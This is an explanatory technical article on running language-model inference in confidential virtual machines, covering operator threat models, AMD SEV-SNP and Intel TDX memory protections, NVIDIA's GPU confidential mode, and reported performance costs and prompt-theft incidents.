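# Running GPU inference inside confidential virtual machines: SEV-SNP, TDX, GPU passthrough and the throughput cost

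## What can a hosting operator see when a model runs on its machines?

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques that protect data while a processor is working on it, even from the processor's owner. AMD's version for server CPUs, SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), appeared in 2021. Intel's version, TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), reached selected cloud providers in 2023. NVIDIA added a confidential computing mode to its GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, starting with the H100 generation of 2022. A company that combines the CPU and GPU protections can run a language model on rented machines and hide both the model and its users' text from the machines' operator.

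### The parts of a rented GPU server

Cloud companies mostly rent out virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer made in software that has its own operating system but runs on a share of a physical server's processors and memory. The hypervisor is the program that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. It has more privilege than any operating system inside them because it controls which physical memory each virtual machine gets. The host, or operator, is whoever controls the physical server and its hypervisor. That may be the cloud company, one of its administrators, or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account.

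The GPU connects to the server's CPU over PCIe (Peripheral Component Interconnect Express), the standard high-speed link for add-on cards. Under GPU passthrough, the hypervisor assigns a physical GPU directly to one virtual machine, whose own driver controls it. Most data moves by direct memory access, in which the driver gives the GPU the address of a buffer in CPU memory and the GPU reads or fills that buffer without the CPU copying each byte.

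*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, each with 183 GB of usable memory. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, links all eight GPUs.

### One request, from prompt to reply

The server loads the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, before it receives any requests. They usually come from an encrypted disk or over an encrypted connection. The virtual machine decrypts them in CPU memory, and the GPU copies them over PCIe into its own memory, where they stay for as long as the server runs. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models that Asad and Grunseid served, has 229 billion parameters. At four bits each, its weights take up at least 115 GB, which stays in memory unencrypted for days or weeks.

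When a user sends a prompt, TLS, the encryption behind "https", protects it until it reaches the program that holds the server's key. In many services, that program is a gateway some distance in front of the model. From there on, the prompt is plain text in CPU memory. The inference server splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number. These numbers can easily be turned back into text, because the list that maps them ships with the model. The GPU then fetches the token numbers over PCIe.

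The GPU now works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass. Each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which the model needs again for every later token. The GPU stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each step reads the cache and adds an entry to it.

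The cache is large. A model with *L* layers, *h* key-value heads (units that work in parallel within a layer), *d* numbers per head and *b* bytes per number stores

2 × *L* × *h* × *d* × *b* bytes per token.

The key-value cache stores a key and a value for each token in every attention layer. In a model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, this takes 147,456 bytes per token, so a 10,000-token document leaves about 1.5 GB in GPU memory. The cache looks like noise, but someone who has the model's weights can recover the prompt from it. In the first layer of a typical model, a token's key depends only on the token and its position, so they can compute that key for every entry in the vocabulary and find the match for each token in the prompt.

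After each decode step, the GPU sends the new token's ID back over PCIe. The inference server converts it to text in CPU memory, and TLS encrypts it again before it goes to the user.

| Place | What lies there unencrypted | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Prompt, output, weights during loading, keys for the disk and for TLS | Hypervisor, host administrator, someone who taps or removes the memory modules |
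| PCIe | Weights during loading, tokens in both directions | Someone with a probe on the connection, or a host that redirects the transfers |
| GPU memory | Weights, KV cache, intermediate results | Host, by mapping GPU memory through PCIe |

None of this takes a host administrator much skill. On a Linux server with the common KVM hypervisor, a virtual machine's memory is part of the memory of an ordinary process on the host, and an administrator can copy it to a file without the customer noticing. Snapshots, a standard hypervisor feature, consist of such a copy.

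Another tenant on the same server has a harder time because the hypervisor is designed to keep tenants apart. The tenant must first find a flaw that lets it break out of its own virtual machine, after which it has the host's powers. Someone with physical access can bypass the software. A technician can easily reach the memory modules and PCIe slots. The memory of a data-centre GPU such as the B200 is harder to reach because it sits inside the same sealed package as the processor.

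### Why encrypting the disk and the network is not enough

Disk encryption protects data at rest, and TLS protects data in transit over a network. Neither protects data in use, because an ordinary processor has to decrypt data before computing on it. A GPU, for example, needs both the prompt and the weights unencrypted to multiply them. The program that decrypts the disk also keeps the key in the same memory as the data, so a host that reads that memory can decrypt everything on the disk.

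Fully homomorphic encryption uses mathematics alone to keep data encrypted while it is processed, but it requires far too much computation to run large language models at normal speeds. Confidential computing requires less computation because it decrypts the data, but only inside a boundary that the hardware closes to the host.

### What the developer and the user stand to lose

Two parties have something on the server that they would rather the operator did not read, and their interests differ.

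The model's developer fears that the weights will be stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer. It argues that running a stolen model costs far less than making one. Making a frontier model takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computing power, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is hard to keep secret and which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

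RAND knows of at least one permanent leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that ranked among the best at the time, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. In both cases, the leaked copy was one the developer had already shared with outsiders. These cases show that leaked weights cannot be recovered, but they are not evidence that operators have copied weights from memory.

Some of the usual defences also weaken on rented hardware. RAND points out that frontier weights run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. This helps a developer who runs the network, but an operator who controls both the network and its monitoring can take as long as it likes to copy the weights. RAND lists confidential computing among its urgent recommendations, and says it is harder to implement than the others but has strong industry backing. Two years later, Gekker, Steratore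 and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most in AI security, and confidential computing ranked fourth in importance. Once a company has published its weights, as RAND notes, it has no reason to guard a particular copy.

Users have reason to protect their prompts even when the model is free to download, because the prompts can be just as sensitive. The evidence here is newer and more direct. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which the industrial security company Dragos put bait into about two million prompts and sent them to AI services. The experiment ran from July to November, according to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026). Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake login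 credentials, so any later use of either showed that someone had read that prompt.

Attackers had compromised three inference providers without the providers knowing. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request that the researchers sent during a few short windows in late October and tried some of the stolen keys within hours. The stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic where it first arrived, at the point where TLS is decrypted to plain text.

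Some of the stolen requests carried the flag "Zero Data Retention", under which a provider is not supposed to store prompts or replies after processing them. One provider, a Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name, fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. In a separate case, the link from one prompt turned up 24 days later in a workplace chat, where people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

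OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes what followed at OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards customers' requests to many such providers. The company removed three providers and withdrew the no-retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model), some of them only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems. According to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the model developer MiniMax then stated publicly that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ones marked for no retention, and had automatically opened some of those links. MiniMax said it found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or replies had otherwise reached third parties.

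The Dragos count is probably a lower bound, since bait reveals a thief only if the thief takes it. The leaks in these accounts came from intruders, from resellers who switched on logging, and from providers whose systems did not apply a setting. None involved a cloud administrator copying a virtual machine's memory. The accounts show that customers had to trust providers to follow a retention flag, because they could not check from outside.

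Protected hardware alone does not settle the question either. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that one of the three providers OpenRouter removed was apparently Phala, which runs only hardware-protected inference. The identification is based on a social media post, though OpenRouter's announcement links to an incident report from Phala.

### What the protection promises, and against whom

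A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software, including more privileged software. A confidential virtual machine is a trusted execution environment that contains a whole virtual machine. The hardware protects its memory and processor state from the host, using encryption keys that the hypervisor never holds. Attestation is a report, signed by the hardware, of what firmware and software is running, which a remote party can check before sending secrets to the virtual machine.

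A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to be able to do. For confidential virtual machines, the attacker is the host, which has full control of the hypervisor and every program outside the protected boundary. It may try to read memory or alter it. Altering memory also threatens secrecy, because a host that could change a few bytes of the inference server's code could switch on logging and have the prompts sent to it.

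A host can also tamper with memory by replaying old data. Suppose a page of memory holds a list of revoked passwords. The host cannot read the encrypted page, but it can save a copy, wait until another password is revoked, and put the old copy back. The old page still decrypts correctly, so the newly revoked password works again. The host could instead swap two encrypted pages or point the virtual machine at the wrong one. Encryption alone prevents none of these attacks, so the hardware must also guarantee that the virtual machine reads back what it last wrote.

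The threat model excludes denial of service, because the operator can always stop the machine and encryption can't prevent that. It also excludes invasive attacks on the chip package, such as grinding a processor open and probing its circuits. Taps on the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its memory modules, fall between invasive attacks and purely software ones, and products differ in how well they withstand them. The customer must also trust the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that has to work correctly for the protection to hold, and this always means trusting the chip makers.

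A confidential VM keeps the host out, but the customer's own software runs inside it, and anyone who takes over a program that reads prompts can read them too. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, a widely used open-source inference engine, to run code on one of the company's servers. According to NEAR AI, the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

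Even when all the protections work, the operator can see when requests arrive, roughly how long prompts and replies are, and how hard the GPUs are working, because it carries the encrypted traffic and supplies the electricity.

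## How do SEV-SNP and TDX shut the host out of a virtual machine?

SEV-SNP and TDX stop the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's memory or changing it unnoticed. The hypervisor still decides how much memory the machine gets and when it runs.

Both designs work mainly by controlling how the processor translates memory addresses. Processors divide memory into pages, usually 4 KB each. The software inside a virtual machine, known as the guest, addresses its pages as if it had a whole computer to itself. The hypervisor keeps a page table that translates each guest address into a real address in the server's memory. On an ordinary server, the host can use the real address to read or overwrite a page, or edit the table so that the guest sees a different page from the one it wrote.

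### SEV-SNP: a hardware record of who owns each page

AMD built its protection in stages. The first version, SEV, encrypted memory. The second, SEV-ES, also encrypted the contents of the processor's registers whenever a virtual machine handed control to the hypervisor. SEV-SNP added protection against tampering. According to AMD's white paper on the design (2020), a virtual machine that reads a private page should get either the data it last wrote there or an error.

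The processor's memory controllers, which exchange data with the memory modules, handle encryption. According to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, each controller contains an engine for AES, the standard cipher. Every confidential virtual machine gets its own random key when it boots. The engine encrypts data as it is written to memory and decrypts it as it is read back, so the data is plain text only inside the processor.

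The AMD Secure Processor manages these keys. It is a small, separate processor on the same chip that has its own memory and runs AMD-signed firmware. The hypervisor must go through it to create or move a confidential virtual machine, and no software on the main processor can read the keys directly.

SEV-SNP uses a reverse map table to stop the host from tampering with encrypted pages. The table holds a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page, so it takes up about 0.4% of the memory it covers. Each entry records whether the page belongs to the hypervisor, the Secure Processor or a particular guest and, for a guest's page, the guest address where it must appear. After translating an address, the CPU checks the entry for all writes and for a guest's reads of its private pages, and blocks the access if the owner or guest address is wrong. It does not check the host's reads because they return only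 encrypted data. The hypervisor can change entries only through special instructions.

The reverse map table ensures that each real page appears at only one guest address, but a host could still assign two real pages to the same guest address and switch between them. SEV-SNP prevents this with page validation. When the hypervisor assigns a page to a guest, the hardware marks the page as not yet validated, and the guest cannot use it as private memory until the guest runs an instruction to validate it. The guest must never validate the same address twice. AMD suggests that the guest either validate all its memory at boot and refuse to validate more, or keep a list of the addresses it has validated. This protection therefore depends on both the guest's operating system and the hardware.

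SEV-SNP can also divide a virtual machine into four privilege levels. Software at the highest level can access all of the guest's private pages and decides which of them the lower levels may read, write or execute. A small security program can run at the highest level, out of reach of malware that has taken over the main operating system. Microsoft Azure uses the highest level for a software layer that lets customers run mostly unmodified operating systems under SEV-SNP.

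### TDX: a trusted program between host and guest

Intel does much of this work in software. The TDX module is an Intel-signed program that runs on the server's main processor in a special mode called SEAM (Secure Arbitration Mode). It sits in a reserved range of memory that the processor closes to all other software and to devices. To load the module, the processor checks and runs one Intel-signed loader, which checks a second, which checks and installs the module (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023, *Intel TDX Demystified*).

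A hypervisor cannot run a confidential virtual machine directly under TDX. It has to call the TDX module, which starts the machine and regains control whenever the machine stops. Before the module returns control to the hypervisor, it saves the guest's register contents in encrypted memory and clears the registers.

TDX's encryption builds on an older Intel feature, multi-key total memory encryption. Each memory controller holds a table of keys, and the top bits of a physical address contain the number of the key to use. When the server boots, its firmware splits these key numbers into a shared group, which the hypervisor may use, and a private group for the TDX module and the confidential virtual machines. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, six bits provide 64 key numbers, of which 60 are private. Each running confidential virtual machine needs its own private key number, so the size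 of the private group limits how many can run at once. The processor generates a random 128-bit key for each machine and never exposes it to software.

Each confidential virtual machine has two page tables. The hypervisor edits the shared one as usual. The secure one translates the guest's private addresses, and only the TDX module can edit it. The hypervisor can request that the module add or remove a page (Intel, 2025). The module first checks its record of every page, which prevents one page from belonging to two guests or appearing at two private addresses. As with SEV-SNP, the guest must accept a new page before using it.

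TDX also gives each 64-byte unit of memory, called a cache line, an owner bit. The memory controller sets this bit to 1 when it writes the line with a private key and to 0 when it writes with any other key. A server can also add a 28-bit authentication code to each line, a checksum that requires a secret key to compute. A random change to the line would have about a one in 268 million chance of passing this check.

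### One page under attack

To see how the two designs differ, suppose the guest keeps the page of revoked passwords from the replay example at guest address A, in real page X.

Under SEV-SNP, a host that reads a guest's private memory gets encrypted data. Under TDX, the host cannot read even the encrypted data. If it tries with a private key ID, the processor raises an error. If it uses a shared key ID, it gets only zeros, according to Cheng and colleagues, or a fixed pattern, according to Intel's TDX white paper.

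A host could try to replay memory by writing an old copy of a guest's page over the current one. Under SEV-SNP, the processor blocks this write because the reverse map table assigns the page to the guest. The host could take the page back, write the old copy and reassign the page to the guest, but the page would then count as unvalidated, and the guest would get an error on its next access. TDX allows the write, but the write clears the owner bit of the affected cache line. When the guest next reads that line, the processor stops it, and the TDX module permanently shuts down the virtual machine.

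The host now tries to remap address A to another page, Y. Under SEV-SNP, it can create an entry for Y and edit its own page table. But Y is not validated, so the guest gets an error when it uses A. Since the guest has already validated A, its operating system can conclude that the host is misbehaving and shut down. Under TDX, the host cannot edit the secure page table. If it asks the module to remove X and add Y, the guest still has to accept Y before using it.

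These checks work against software. Someone who can write to the memory modules directly bypasses the reverse map table and can set the TDX owner bit to any value. The authentication code catches altered data, but an attacker can still restore an old line along with its old code and pass the check, because the code does not depend on when the processor wrote the line. AMD's white paper treats attacks on the memory bus while a virtual machine is running as out of scope, and Intel's does the same for physical replay. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* page describes TDX too broadly as protection against "the host and physical attacks".

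### Why the same data always encrypts the same way

Both companies use AES in a mode called XTS, which encrypts each 16-byte block of data *P* as

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*.

Here *E* is AES encryption with the virtual machine's key, ⊕ is bitwise exclusive or, and *T* is a value computed from the block's address in memory. *T* differs between addresses, so the same data encrypts differently at each one. The encryption is still deterministic because *T* does not change over time. If the guest writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is identical.

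A stronger scheme would mix a fresh number into every write and store it for decryption. At eight bytes for every 64-byte line, these numbers would take up an extra eighth of the memory, and the processor would have to fetch them as well as the data. According to Keysight (2025), vendors chose the deterministic mode because a server's encryption has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes per second. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the earliest designs encrypted at most 256 MB, which was small enough for randomised encryption.

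SEV-SNP and TDX both encrypt memory deterministically, so anyone who can watch the encrypted data can tell when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier one. In the 2020 SEV-SNP design, the host's software can do this. TDX hides the encrypted data from software but not from a probe on the memory bus. The Hacker News (2025) reports a physical attack that exploited the deterministic encryption of both.

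### What the hardware records at launch

The host supplies the first software that a confidential virtual machine runs, so it could supply a malicious version. SEV-SNP and TDX therefore both compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of the initial memory pages and their positions. These pages usually contain the boot firmware, and they must not contain secrets because they arrive unencrypted.

The basic hash does not cover software that loads later, such as the operating system's kernel. On AMD, the hypervisor can place hashes of the kernel and its boot settings in the initial pages, so the launch measurement includes them. TDX provides four extra registers, which the guest updates as it boots. For each new entry, the TDX module replaces the register's value with a hash of that value joined to the entry, so software cannot erase an earlier entry.

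The attestation report then carries these measurements to the customer. In *Confidential VMs Explained*, Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024) measured the time needed to obtain a report as 6.19 milliseconds on AMD and 2.75 on Intel.

| | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted components, besides the processor and the guest's own software | Secure Processor and its firmware | TDX module, its loaders, and a signing program called the quoting enclave |
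| Integrity protection | Reverse map table blocks the host's writes; guest validates pages | Owner bit and optional authentication code reveal the host's writes; module controls the secure page table; guest accepts pages |
| Launch measurement | Initial pages, their positions and types; optionally the kernel and boot settings | Initial pages and their positions; four further registers for software loaded later |
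| Signature on the report | Secure Processor signs with a key unique to the chip and its firmware versions | Quoting enclave signs with a key certified through Intel |

The quoting enclave runs outside the virtual machine under SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting individual programs, so TDX reports are only as trustworthy as SGX.

The guest's software makes up most of the trusted code. Misono and colleagues counted about 2.3 million lines in the Linux kernel they used, compared with 29,000 in AMD's firmware and 45,000 in the TDX module. However, 54% of the published vulnerabilities they found up to June 2024 involved the underlying firmware. That count includes vulnerabilities in AMD's older SEV versions.

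### Private pages, shared pages and the GPU

Both designs let the guest use one bit in the guest address to mark each memory page as private or shared. The guest keeps its programs and data in private pages and communicates with the outside through shared pages, which the host can read and write. It needs shared pages because a virtual machine that kept all its memory private could not send or receive anything.

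Ordinary devices can use only a guest's shared pages. Their direct memory access requests pass through a separate translation unit. SEV-SNP also checks these requests against the reverse map table, so a device cannot write to a guest's private page and gets encrypted data if it reads one. Under TDX, the processor aborts any device request that uses a private key number. Both designs treat devices as hostile because the host controls them and the guest cannot tell whether a card is genuine or has been tampered with.

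To send data to a device, the guest copies it from a private page into a staging buffer in shared memory, where the device reads it. Incoming data takes the same route in reverse. The host can read or alter anything in the buffer, so the guest must encrypt secrets before copying them there and check whatever comes back. Newer extensions, SEV-TIO and TDX Connect, let a device that the guest has verified access private memory directly.

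The staging buffer suits disks and network cards, which can store or forward encrypted data without decrypting it. A GPU, however, has to compute on unencrypted weights and prompts. If a host passed an ordinary GPU through to a confidential virtual machine, the driver would have to leave the weights and prompts readable in shared memory. The GPU would also keep them in its own memory, which neither SEV-SNP nor TDX protects. The GPU therefore needs its own protection and a key that it shares with the virtual machine but not with the host.

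### What the CPU protection costs by itself

Misono and colleagues compared confidential and ordinary virtual machines on the same hardware, without a GPU. They used a 96-core AMD EPYC server and an Intel Xeon server with two 56-core processors, and ran the same version of Linux in every guest for most tests. Intel supplied the Xeon server and approved the results for publication. The software was an early version from 2024, and the boot times in particular may have changed since.

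| Test | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Boot with 64 GB of memory | 4.5 s → 9.2 s or 15.0 s, depending on kernel version | 3.2 s → 15.9 s |
| First use of 32 GB of memory | 17.6 s → 28.1 s | 15.2 s → 29.1 s |
| Simple call to the hypervisor | 1.1 µs → 3.9 µs | 1.8 µs → 12.1 µs |
| Average slowdown on a set of memory tests | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| Throughput loss, language model on the CPU | 16% | 18% |
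| The same, with idle polling | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Throughput loss, heavy network traffic (TCP) | 21% | 60% |

An inference server that runs for weeks goes through the slow boot and the slow first use of memory only once. Booting takes longer partly because the host has to separate the guest's memory from its own. With 256 GB of memory, booting took 31 seconds on AMD (with the slower kernel) and 24 on Intel. The first use of memory is slow because the guest has to validate or accept each page. When the researchers used the same memory again, the difference from an ordinary virtual machine was less than 5%.

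Encrypting and checking memory slows the machine by a few percent for as long as it runs. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports similar figures from the vendor for an earlier AMD generation, with losses of about 4% on a standard set of processor tests and 2% on server-side Java.

Exits, in which a virtual machine hands control to the hypervisor, can reduce throughput much more. BERT, the small, early language model in the table, ran on 64 virtual processors on AMD and 56 on Intel, and its threads often had to wait for one another. An idle virtual processor normally halts, which causes an exit, and waking it causes more exits. On Intel, the researchers counted about 99,000 calls to the hypervisor per second. At roughly 10 extra microseconds each, these calls would take up only about 2% of the 56 processors' time, so most of the 18% loss probably came from threads waiting for others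 to wake up. With idle polling, a virtual processor runs in a loop instead of halting. This recovered most of the lost throughput, but the processors then look fully busy to the host all the time.

Such results depend heavily on the set-up. On UDP, a simpler network protocol than TCP, TDX lost 81% of its throughput with the default settings and 28% with idle polling. Misono and colleagues could not reproduce an earlier finding by Yan and Gopalan that SEV-SNP lost only 3–4% on UDP.

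The staging buffer causes nearly all of the loss for heavy TCP traffic. When the researchers made an ordinary virtual machine, with no memory encryption, send its traffic through such a buffer, it lost 19% of its throughput on AMD and 57% on Intel, almost as much as the confidential machines did. The Intel figure is higher partly because the ordinary Intel machine was much faster, at 302 gigabits per second compared with 91 on AMD, and was already using nearly all of its processor time. The extra copying competed with the network traffic for the same processors.

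## How is a passed-through GPU brought inside the protection?

A GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, but it cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, and the host can read and alter traffic on the PCIe bus between them. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory and encrypts data crossing the bus with keys that only the virtual machine and the GPU hold.

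Graviton, a 2018 research design, changed the GPU unit that receives commands, but its designers could test it only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is closed. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection between the CPU and GPU, but it did not protect against physical attacks on PCIe or GPU memory.

NVIDIA could change its own chips, and it sold the first commercial version of this protection with the H100. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the later Blackwell and Rubin generations support it too. NVIDIA has published little about the internals. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed them in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, using an H100 in a server with AMD SEV-SNP processors. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls from its closed-source software, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They could not observe the firmware inside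 the GPU, so some of their findings are inferences.

### From reset to a shared secret

The host first switches the GPU to confidential mode, either over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for managing the server remotely. The setting takes effect at the next reset. Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that the GPU locks its memory during this reset until its firmware has erased it, so nobody can read what the previous customer left behind. The firmware also sets up a firewall against the host.

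An untrusted host therefore controls the GPU's confidential mode. It could leave the mode off, or choose a developer mode that keeps the encryption but opens the GPU's performance counters, from which an observer might infer what the GPU is doing. The customer has to detect either setting by checking the GPU's attestation report before sending any secrets. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, a GPU in developer mode fails attestation.

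The GPU contains several small processors and engines that run the protection:

| Part of the GPU | Role in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the firmware of the GSP |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on keys with the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks and decrypts commands, and erases memory |
| Copy engines | Move data into and out of protected memory, decrypting or encrypting it on the way |

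These processors use secure boot, in which each piece of code checks NVIDIA's signature on the next before running it. NVIDIA builds the first piece permanently into the FSP. Some boards also have an external security chip that checks the FSP's firmware.

On an H100, the driver inside the virtual machine puts the GSP's firmware in shared memory and sends the FSP the firmware's address, hashes and signature. The FSP copies the first part into the GPU, checks the signature and starts it. That part then loads and checks the rest. The host can alter the firmware in shared memory, but the altered copy will fail the signature check. A valid signature proves only that NVIDIA wrote the firmware. Old versions with known flaws also have valid signatures, so attestation reports the version too.

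SEC2 starts last, according to an NVIDIA engineer cited by Gu and colleagues. Its exact role is less clear. In an NVIDIA talk, the FSP turns on confidential mode and handles attestation, but in NVIDIA's patents SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security, since the customer has to trust both processors anyway. The startup sequence also varies between GPU generations, and on Blackwell SEC2 can start the GSP.

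The driver and the GSP then open a session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and exchanging keys. The session uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. In the textbook version, both sides know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup> mod *p*. The GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup> mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get

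*g*<sup>*ab*</sup> mod *p*.

The host sees both messages but cannot feasibly compute this result from them. It could still pose as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU, and read everything it passed between them. To prevent this, the driver needs a certificate that ties the session to a genuine NVIDIA chip.

The session lasts only while the driver stays loaded. According to an NVIDIA operations guide (2025), unloading the driver destroys the keys, and the GPU accepts no new session until a reset has erased its memory. A host therefore cannot move a running GPU to another virtual machine and read the first customer's data from there. Because drivers normally unload when nothing is using the GPU, NVIDIA tells customers to run a background program that keeps the driver loaded.

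### A key for each engine and direction

The driver and the GPU do not encrypt everything with one key. They derive many keys from the shared secret, and Gu and colleagues list 44 on the H100:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Management commands and replies | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers to and from the driver | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory errors, from GPU to CPU | 2 |
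| SEC2 | Commands and data from applications and kernel drivers, from CPU to GPU | 4 |
| SEC2 | Commands to erase memory | 2 |
| Copy engines | Bulk data: 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels | 32 |

Each direction has its own key, so the host cannot send the virtual machine's encrypted messages back to it as if they came from the GPU. The two privilege levels separate applications from the operating system's drivers, so an application that holds its own keys cannot forge a driver's messages.

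SEC2's keys come in pairs, one for encrypting data and one for signing commands. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so it has no keys for sending data back, and its signals to the driver are unprotected.

### What the host can still read

A CPU controls a PCIe device through base address registers (BARs), which make parts of the device appear as ordinary memory addresses. Normally, a host administrator can use these addresses to read and change the GPU's control registers and memory.

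In confidential mode, a hardware filter called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of the control registers. A firewall also blocks the host from the compute protected region, which covers most of the GPU's memory. Once a compute engine has used this region, the GPU blocks that engine from all memory outside it, so a faulty or malicious program on the GPU cannot write the weights where the host could read them. Copy engines can access memory both inside and outside the region, but they encrypt whatever they take out.

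The H100 also blocks several indirect ways of accessing the card. Nertney writes that it disables its hardware debugging port and performance counters, and that the management controller can read little more than whether the card is healthy.

Gu and colleagues tested the register filter by reading the H100's whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in all. They did this with confidential mode off and then on:

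| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. The host needs some registers to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA does not publish what the remaining ones contain, and Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain them. The scan tested only reads, so a host might still be able to write to some registers. A zero can mean either a hidden register or an address with no register behind it.

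After start-up, the driver accepts no work until software in the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready. NVIDIA's attestation tool does this after a successful check. But according to NVIDIA's release notes, users can also mark the GPU as ready by hand, and developer mode does so automatically, so the mark does not prove that anyone has checked the GPU.

### One copy to the GPU

Suppose an inference server has to send the GPU a prompt of 10,000 tokens. At four bytes per token number, this comes to 40 KB. The copy takes five steps:

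1. The server puts the token numbers in private memory and tells CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, to copy them.
2. The CUDA driver encrypts them on the CPU, using an application key for one copy engine, and writes the result to the staging buffer with an authentication tag.
3. The copy engine fetches the encrypted data over PCIe.
4. The copy engine computes the tag again with its own copy of the key. If the tags match, it decrypts the data into the protected region. If they differ, the transfer fails.
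5. The GPU puts an encrypted completion signal in the staging buffer, and the driver checks it.

The copy engine encrypts the ID of each token the model produces, and the driver decrypts it in private memory. When the server loads the model, the weights take the same route as the prompt.

The encryption is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It encrypts a counter to make a stream of random-looking bits, then combines these with the data:

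*C<sub>i</sub>* = *P<sub>i</sub>* ⊕ *E*(*N* ‖ *i*).

Here *P<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th 16-byte block of the message, *E* is AES encryption with the session key, and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. *N* is the initialisation vector, a 96-bit number that changes with every message. AES-GCM then computes the tag from all the encrypted blocks, using the same key and *N*.

Because *N* changes, the same prompt encrypts differently each time. This hides repetition, unlike the deterministic memory encryption of SEV-SNP and TDX. But *N* must never repeat under one key. If it did, the host could take the exclusive or of the two encrypted messages, which would cancel *E* and leave *P* ⊕ *P*′, the exclusive or of the two plaintexts. Someone who knew or guessed one plaintext could then work out the other.

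*N* also prevents replay. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the sender and receiver each keep their own count and increase it after every message. If the host resends an old message, the receiver's count has already increased, so the tag no longer matches.

The keys need replacing before *N* runs out, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software does this automatically. According to NVIDIA's release notes from the same month, key replacement was not yet supported on Blackwell GPUs or in the mode that assigns eight Hopper GPUs to one virtual machine. In the eight-GPU mode, the application crashes when *N* runs out, and the customer has to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. NVIDIA also warns that heavy use of one key gives an eavesdropper more encrypted data to use in trying to break it.

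The GPU's copy engines have their own AES hardware, but the CPU encrypts and decrypts in software. Yang, Sonji and Jog confirmed this on an H100 with Intel TDX in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*. The driver used OpenSSL and the processor's AES instructions, which makes the CPU a bottleneck for large transfers.

Yang and colleagues call the staging buffer a bounce buffer and describe it as shared memory obtained through the Linux kernel's standard functions for devices. Gu and colleagues describe buffers that NVIDIA's driver sets up and manages. The two accounts are compatible, since a driver can get shared pages from the kernel and then manage them itself. Applications have to encrypt any secrets that pass through the staging buffer for network traffic, but NVIDIA's driver encrypts GPU data for them, so most applications run without changes.

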